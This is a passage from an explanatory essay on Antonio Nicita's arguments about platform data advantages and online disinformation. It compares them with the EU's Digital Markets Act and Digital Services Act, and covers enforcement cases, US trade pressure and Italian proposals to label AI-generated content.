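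The second recommendation, publishing benchmarks for similar products, would fill part of that gap, and the DMA has no real equivalent. If a seller's sales rise by 40 per cent in three months, the DMA entitles it to see that figure and the data behind it as they arise. But the seller would also need to know, for example, that similar products usually grow by 5 per cent at this stage and that only one in ten grows by more than 25 per cent. Only the platform knows this. Publishing such benchmarks looks like the most practical of the three proposals, because it would cost little and, if the groups were large enough, reveal no individual firm's results. In a new market with only two or three comparable products, however, a benchmark would reveal a rival's sales, and Glass and colleagues expect the platform's advantage to be largest in new markets.

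For aggregate data, the nearest match is the duty to share search data, which covers one kind of service and benefits only other search engines. Privacy also limits what is shared. Google's first version of the dataset included only queries that at least thirty signed-in users had typed over thirteen months, and DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, objected that this removed about 99 per cent of queries. Rare and new queries are the ones from which a rival would learn something it did not already know. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must provide.

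The DMA does more than the 2023 paper asks in one respect. It lets users of a gatekeeper's service have their data sent to another firm continuously and in real time, so a rival gets updates that an ordinary download would not provide. But the data covers only the users who sign up, and they are probably too few to show that a particular product is quickly becoming popular.

### The objections

Critics complained early on that the DMA would impose the same list of duties on firms with very different businesses. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objected that the DMA would ban practices instead of examining their effects. A ban could then cover conduct that is harmful from an advertising company but harmless from a firm that sells phones. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 instead lets the competition authority write separate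 rules for each powerful platform, as ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, explains.

The DMA is less uniform than the objection suggests. The search-data rule, for example, applies only to search engines. Galli (2026), in *La regolazione dei mercati digitali*, distinguishes duties that apply directly from those that the Commission and the gatekeeper coordinate on applying, so the Commission can specify what a particular company must do. Tailoring duties to each firm also takes time. The British authority did not designate its first firms until October 2025, a year and a half after gatekeepers had to start complying with the DMA. Harta, Kullas and Gasparotti, who analysed the Commission's proposal for the think tank cep, welcomed fixed duties because antitrust proceedings are so long. They complained that the proposal did not define precisely enough when the Commission could designate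 a firm below the thresholds.

A second objection is that people lose the convenience of services that work together. The clearest example is Google Maps. Europeans used to open it by clicking on the map in Google's search results, but Google removed that link to comply with the DMA. The economists Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi compared European countries with others and found that more people then took the extra step of searching for Google Maps by name, with no sign of a move to rival map services. Google could have complied by offering a choice of maps, but it had little reason to pick the option that would help its rivals most.

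The result is also some evidence against Nicita's theory of the informational aftermarket, which implies that breaking a link between services should make people compare alternatives. Many people seem to have simply wanted Google Maps. Some evidence from browsers supports the theory. The DMA requires phones to ask users which browser they want, and Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany, although from a low base. Both cases suggest that it matters whether people are asked to choose, but neither provides much evidence about data.

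The objection about innovation is harder to settle. Bauer, Pandya and Sharma argue in *EU Export of Regulatory Overreach* that broad and rigid rules may hold back technology and investment, especially in emerging economies that copy the European model. Apple gave critics an example in June 2024, when it said it would hold back three new features in the EU because of the DMA's requirements on working with other companies' products. One of them, its AI system Apple Intelligence, reached European iPhones in April 2025, so Europeans lost some months of use. Supporters of the law can reply with Glass and colleagues' argument that start-ups innovate less if they expect a platform to copy them or buy them cheaply. Unlike delayed features, the start-ups that platforms discourage cannot be counted, and neither side has a measure of the overall effect.

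### Enforcement and American pressure

The Commission issued its first fines under the DMA on 23 April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either let the company combine their personal data for advertising or pay for a subscription. Each fine was roughly 0.15 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover; the maximum is 10 per cent.

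Apple changed its terms in June 2025, replacing some of its charges with new ones, and appealed in July. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer Europeans a free version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The Meta decision matters more for Nicita's argument because it concerns the combining of data. The Commission reached it about thirteen months after opening the investigation, whereas Google's price-comparison fine took more than six years. Fixed rules have made enforcement faster, but Meta's new offer still came almost two years after the duty began to apply.

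The fines also became a trade dispute. Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025) reported that the White House had broadly defined the kinds of foreign regulation that could lead to more tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules that he thought discriminated against American companies, according to Eunews (2025). The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* says the dispute entered that summer's trade talks, where the two sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". A brief from the Rome institute IAI notes that six of the seven gatekeepers are American. The thresholds do not mention nationality, but the institute thinks this defence no longer has any political effect.

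The Commission has not avoided this pressure by using antitrust law. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion under Article 102 for favouring its own advertising technology, and Trump again threatened to retaliate. Nicita's case for ex ante regulation rests on what authorities can find out and how fast they can act. It applies less when an authority knows enough to act but has to consider how the decision will harm trade.

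The next disputes are about cloud computing and AI. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be subject to the DMA even though they do not meet its thresholds, using the power that Harta and colleagues found too vague. Glass and colleagues would leave cloud computing out of an inquiry into data advantages. Their view is compatible with the Commission's investigation, because businesses may find it hard to leave a cloud provider even if it learns nothing useful from their data.

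AI came up in the Commission's first review of the DMA, on which it consulted the public from July to September 2025. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argued against making AI a separate regulated category, because the term covers many different technologies and uses. That is reasonable, but the law already lists virtual assistants as a core platform service. By Glass and colleagues' reasoning, an assistant that people use to search and shop could let the company that owns it see what they want before other companies do, whatever technology it runs on. Nicita's own proposals on AI have dealt with a different problem. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Pd, Meloni chiede oggi cio' che la sua maggioranza boccia dal 2023*, he and fellow senator Lorenzo Basso complained on 10 June 2026 that the governing majority had blocked their plan, first presented in November 2023,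 for a compulsory label on AI-generated video, images, voices and text.

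## How does he explain online disinformation, and how does the Digital Services Act compare?

Nicita thinks disinformation spreads online partly because people like news that confirms what they already believe, and partly because platforms use that preference to choose what to show them. In *The Market for Truths* (*Il mercato delle verità*), Nicita (2021) asks why having so many sources to choose from leads people away from the truth. If choice is part of the problem, adding more sources won't solve it, and Nicita calls for new rules. The DSA's duties on systemic risk address some of the same issues, but the law does not make false statements illegal.

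### From a market for ideas to a market for truths

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people who silence an opinion lose a chance to correct their own errors. In 1919 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes compared free debate to a market in which ideas compete for acceptance. On this view, governments can leave false ideas alone because people will reject them, as buyers reject bad products.

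News is poorly suited to this kind of competition. Checking a story costs much more than inventing one, and readers often can't tell how good a story was even after reading it. A false belief can also harm other people, as when someone refuses a vaccine because of a rumour and then infects a neighbour. Biondo, an Italian scholar who cites Nicita's 2022 book with Manganelli, suggests that the market metaphor is still useful because it draws attention to this harm to others.

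In *Pluralismo e democrazia nella società digitale. E' tempo di regole?*, undated slides for the Italian policy foundation ASTRID, Nicita adds two problems: people are biased and overloaded with information, and algorithms select what they see. Pluralism requires people to come across views they did not ask for, but an algorithm that matches people with what they like does the opposite.

Nicita calls the result a market for truths, where "plausible facts" are bought and sold according to demand. People argue about what to make of the facts, as they do in a market for ideas, but they also choose the facts.

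An invented example shows how the two problems combine. A platform can show 1,000 users either a false story that an election was rigged or an accurate story that it was not. Of these users, 600 already suspect fraud. The false story would attract clicks from 30 per cent of the suspicious users and 5 per cent of the others. The accurate story would attract clicks from 10 per cent of the suspicious users and 20 per cent of the others.

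| What the platform shows | Clicks | People who see the false story |
|---|---|---|
| The accurate story to everyone | 140 | 0 |
| The false story to everyone | 200 | 1,000 |
| To each group, the story it prefers | 260 | 600 |

A platform funded by advertising would choose the last option. But profiling is not the root of the problem here, because if both groups preferred the accurate story, the platform would earn most by showing it to everyone. Profiling makes the bias more profitable and ensures that the suspicious users never see the accurate story. Without profiling, a platform that ranked stories by clicks would show the false story to all 1,000 users.

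Nicita also blames both causes. His book has separate sections on lying to others and lying to oneself. According to its publisher's summary, algorithmic selection based on personal data worsens polarisation, which implies that some polarisation already existed. As a senator, he has taken the same position. An Il Foglio headline, *Bisogna educare alla consapevolezza dei social e regolamentarne l'algoritmo*, quotes him as saying that people need to learn awareness of social media and that the algorithm needs regulating.

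A well-profiled user in the informational aftermarket gets a worse deal without noticing, but users in the market for truths may get exactly what they want. Making it easier for them to take their data to a competitor would therefore do little good, because the competitor would learn the same tastes and serve them too.

### Two kinds of pluralism and Coase's paradox

*The Market for Truths* distinguishes pluralism as fairness from pluralism as competition. In media regulation, fairness means that each of the main viewpoints gets a proper hearing, even within a single channel. Italy's rules on airtime for parties during election campaigns, which AGCOM enforces, are an example. Competition means that the public can choose among many independent outlets, which is why countries limit how much of the media one owner can control.

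The competition standard is easy to meet online because there are millions of sources, but meeting it means little because each user sees only a few of them. Fairness is hard even to check because every feed is different. The fairness standard also suits opinions better than facts. A broadcaster can give two candidates ten minutes each, but giving ten minutes each to a correct and an invented vote count would mislead viewers.

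Nicita borrows a paradox from the economist Ronald Coase about whether the state should intervene at all. In a 1974 essay, Coase observed that intellectuals tend to want goods regulated because they think consumers choose badly and governments can help. With ideas, they assume that consumers choose well and governments can't be trusted. Coase saw no reason to make opposite assumptions about the same consumers and governments. He suspected that the reason was self-interest, since intellectuals make their living in the market for ideas.

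One could resolve the paradox by regulating ideas more or goods less, and Coase was generally sceptical of regulation. Nicita discusses the paradox in a chapter that he ends by asking which rules the market for truths needs. But there is a good reason to treat the two markets differently: governments have a strong motive to suppress ideas that threaten them, and seldom have such a motive when they test consumer products.

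Nicita follows the paradox with a section on the right "to (not) be (dis)informed", which combines a right to information with a right not to be misled. Piva (2022) writes that Italian lawyers now take it for granted that the constitution's protection of free expression includes rights to inform, to be informed and not to be disinformed. It is less clear who would have to uphold the last of these rights. If platforms must uphold it for their users, somebody has to decide which claims are false.

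### A false election claim under the DSA

Suppose a video falsely claims that officials counted thousands of postal votes twice. Such a video could be illegal in Italy, where the criminal code punishes false news that could disturb public order, but assume this one names nobody and breaks no law. A very large platform's recommender system then shows it to millions of people.

The DSA does not require the platform to remove the video, because other EU or national laws determine what is illegal and this video is lawful. If someone reports it under the notice-and-action rules, the platform must decide promptly and carefully. The platform doesn't have to look for copies, since the DSA rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. It may remove the video if its own terms forbid such claims, but it must then give the uploader its reasons. The uploader can appeal to the platform and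 go to an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding.

The duties on systemic risk are more relevant. The platform must assess its risks, including those to public debate, at least once a year, and the assessment must cover its recommender system. If the platform finds a serious risk, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce it. It might rank unverified claims lower or attach fact-checks, but the law leaves the choice to the platform. Independent auditors check its compliance every year.

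Users can also switch to the feed without profiling, but whether that helps depends on how that feed ranks posts. Guess and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with Meta during the 2020 American election in which thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the normal feed, and their political attitudes did not change measurably. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its normal algorithm during the experiment, which may have made that algorithm look better than usual.

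Finally, researchers approved by a national regulator can ask the platform for internal data to study such risks. With it, they could test whether the system promotes false election claims more than accurate reports, something outsiders can otherwise only guess.

Nicita's slides list audits, transparency and co-regulation among the open questions, and the DSA has a version of each. Co-regulation means public authorities set the aims and supervise while companies help work out the details. For example, the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began as a voluntary agreement in 2018 and became a formal code under the DSA in 2025.

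Nicita's argument would go further than the DSA on pluralism and on the rights of individual viewers. Under the DSA, a platform must consider risks to media pluralism, but viewers of the video have no right to see an accurate account of the vote. A right not to be disinformed might oblige the platform to send a correction to everyone who had watched it. This would not remove any speech, but it would still require an authority or fact-checker whom viewers trusted to say what happened.

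### Labels for AI-generated content

Nicita's most specific proposal on false content is a mandatory label for AI-generated material, which he accused the majority of blocking in June 2026. The label appears in a bill of 19 October 2023 that he presented with twenty other senators, *Misure sulla trasparenza dei contenuti generati da intelligenza artificiale*. The bill would cover all editorial content, including text, that an AI system had created in whole or in part. Anyone who published such content would have to place a visible notice at its beginning and end. AGCOM would have sixty days to write the detailed rules, including penalties and procedures for removing unlabelled content.

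Such a label would help a viewer who might take a fake recording of a candidate for a real one. It would do nothing about the false claim of double-counted votes if a person had written and filmed it. It would also apply to an accurate article with one paragraph drafted by AI. As more writers use these tools, the label would appear on so much content that readers might stop noticing it. The EU's AI Act is narrower because publishers need not label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

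The bill goes further than the DSA in one respect, because it would allow the removal of truthful content that lacked a label. Under the DSA, marking deepfakes is only one of the measures a very large platform may use to reduce risks. A 2025 article, *La governance della "disinformazione aumentata" tra Digital Services Act e AI Act*, describes the DSA and the AI Act as complementary but not always perfectly aligned.

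Nicita and his colleagues also tried to amend Italy's own AI bill to require clear identification of all AI-produced content. The Italian Senate lists the amendment as inadmissible, so it failed without a vote on its merits.

The Senate's broader effort against disinformation has stalled too. In March 2026 every party except the Five Star Movement, which abstained, voted for a commission of inquiry into false information. Eight months later the Senate's president had still not appointed its members, as Gonzato (2026) reports in *Al Senato c'è una commissione contro la disinformazione che non funziona*. The Five Star senator Elisa Pirro had objected that the commission's power to report journalists to their professional body could restrict press freedom.

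### The free-speech objection

Critics make a similar objection to the DSA. L'Indipendente's *Perché il Digital Service Act è un rischio per la libertà* (2023) warned that the law's provisions on disinformation and crises could narrow freedom of speech. In a serious crisis affecting public security or health, the Commission can require very large platforms to assess their part in it and take temporary measures.

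The Commission says the DSA does not require platforms to suppress lawful content, as PYMNTS reported in its coverage of Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States. That is accurate, but a platform that can be fined for doing too little about risks to public debate may still find it safest to demote or delete lawful posts that look doubtful.

The dispute over Meta shows how this pressure works. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would replace its American fact-checkers with notes written by users. Brussels Signal's *EU threatens Meta with fines after Zuckerberg backs Trump* (2025), an article hostile to the DSA, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called fact-checking a key way of reducing the risks the law covers. He warned that a similar move in Europe could expose Meta to fines. De La Feld's *Meta, EU rejects accusations of censorship* (2025) reports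 that the Commission also said platforms could choose another method if it was effective. Meta kept its fact-checking partners in Europe, and an expert quoted in XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn* thinks EU regulation was one of the main reasons. So the DSA probably influenced how Meta treats lawful speech, although nobody ordered it to remove any.

There is also an objection of principle. A speaker in the talk *Disinformazione contro libertà di espressione* notes that European law has generally punished speech only when it actually damages a protected interest, such as a person's reputation, and not when it might cause damage in the future. The DSA's duties on systemic risk concern possible damage, though they apply to the platform's systems and don't penalize people for what they say.

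Nicita takes these objections seriously. In his slides, he cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a majority can't fairly impose a law on people whom it has prevented from arguing against it. Nicita also warns that going beyond platforms' own terms of service could be counterproductive, and he notes that disinformation spreads through mainstream media as well. A law about platforms would not address that part of the problem.

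Nicita seems to reply that platforms already exercise power over speech. He lists four positions on moderation, from rejecting it as censorship to accepting it but not leaving it to the companies. He calls the fourth "the moon and the finger", after the saying about a fool who looks at the finger when a wise man points at the moon. For Nicita, the moon is the relationship between free speech and power. Giulia Napoli makes the argument more fully in Califano, Fabrizzi and Sartor's *Disinformazione digitale* (2026). She describes a risk of "private censorship" by companies that use contracts and algorithms to decide what people see, without democratic control. This is a good case for transparency and rights of appeal, but a weaker one for letting a public authority judge which lawful claims are false.

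### How much does disinformation change beliefs?

The case for intervention also depends on how much harm disinformation does. Parito (2025), in *La disinformazione digitale e le politiche dell'Unione europea*, considers disinformation a real danger to democracy but acknowledges that the evidence on cause and effect is not yet a solid basis for regulation. Napoli finds no definitive proof that AI systems altered the results of the 2016 American election, the Brexit referendum or the 2024 Romanian election, though she thinks the risk of interference is growing.

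Exposure is also very uneven. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) followed about 16,000 American voters on Twitter during the 2016 campaign and found that 1 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake-news sources. The heaviest consumers were probably looking for such material, which fits Nicita's claim that demand matters, but the concentration is harder to square with his picture of a whole public immersed in a market for truths.

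Algorithms can still change opinions. In a 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues (2026), users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, possibly because users kept following accounts they had found through it. But the experiment measured political opinions, which people can change without believing anything false.

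Nicita's argument doesn't depend on disinformation changing who wins elections, because democratic debate suffers if people no longer agree on basic facts. But this harm is harder to measure than votes, so it is also harder to tell whether a remedy is proportionate.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission opened many investigations in the DSA's first years but was slow to finish them. In January 2025 Eunews reported that the Commission was finding it increasingly difficult to conclude cases against X, Meta and TikTok. One TikTok case closely resembles the election example. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, the Commission began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to address the risks from its recommender system and political advertising.

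The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. Vicinanza (2026) calls the approach rather prudent, because the decision left out the more controversial charges about content moderation. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and X's owner, Elon Musk, attacked the decision anyway. Later that month, citing what it called censorship, the United States barred entry to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

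The finding on researchers is the most useful part of the decision for Nicita's argument, because he and his critics need independent data to establish how much an algorithm adds to people's existing biases.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a new case about X's chatbot, Grok, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. It also extended its earlier investigation to cover X's recommender system, including a planned switch to one based on Grok. The recommender investigation is closer to Nicita's main concern than the fine is, but a breach is harder to prove. The Commission has to establish what the system promotes, what harm could follow and which measures would have been reasonable to show that X did too little about the system's risks, whereas an inspector can see that an advertising archive lacks the advertiser's name.
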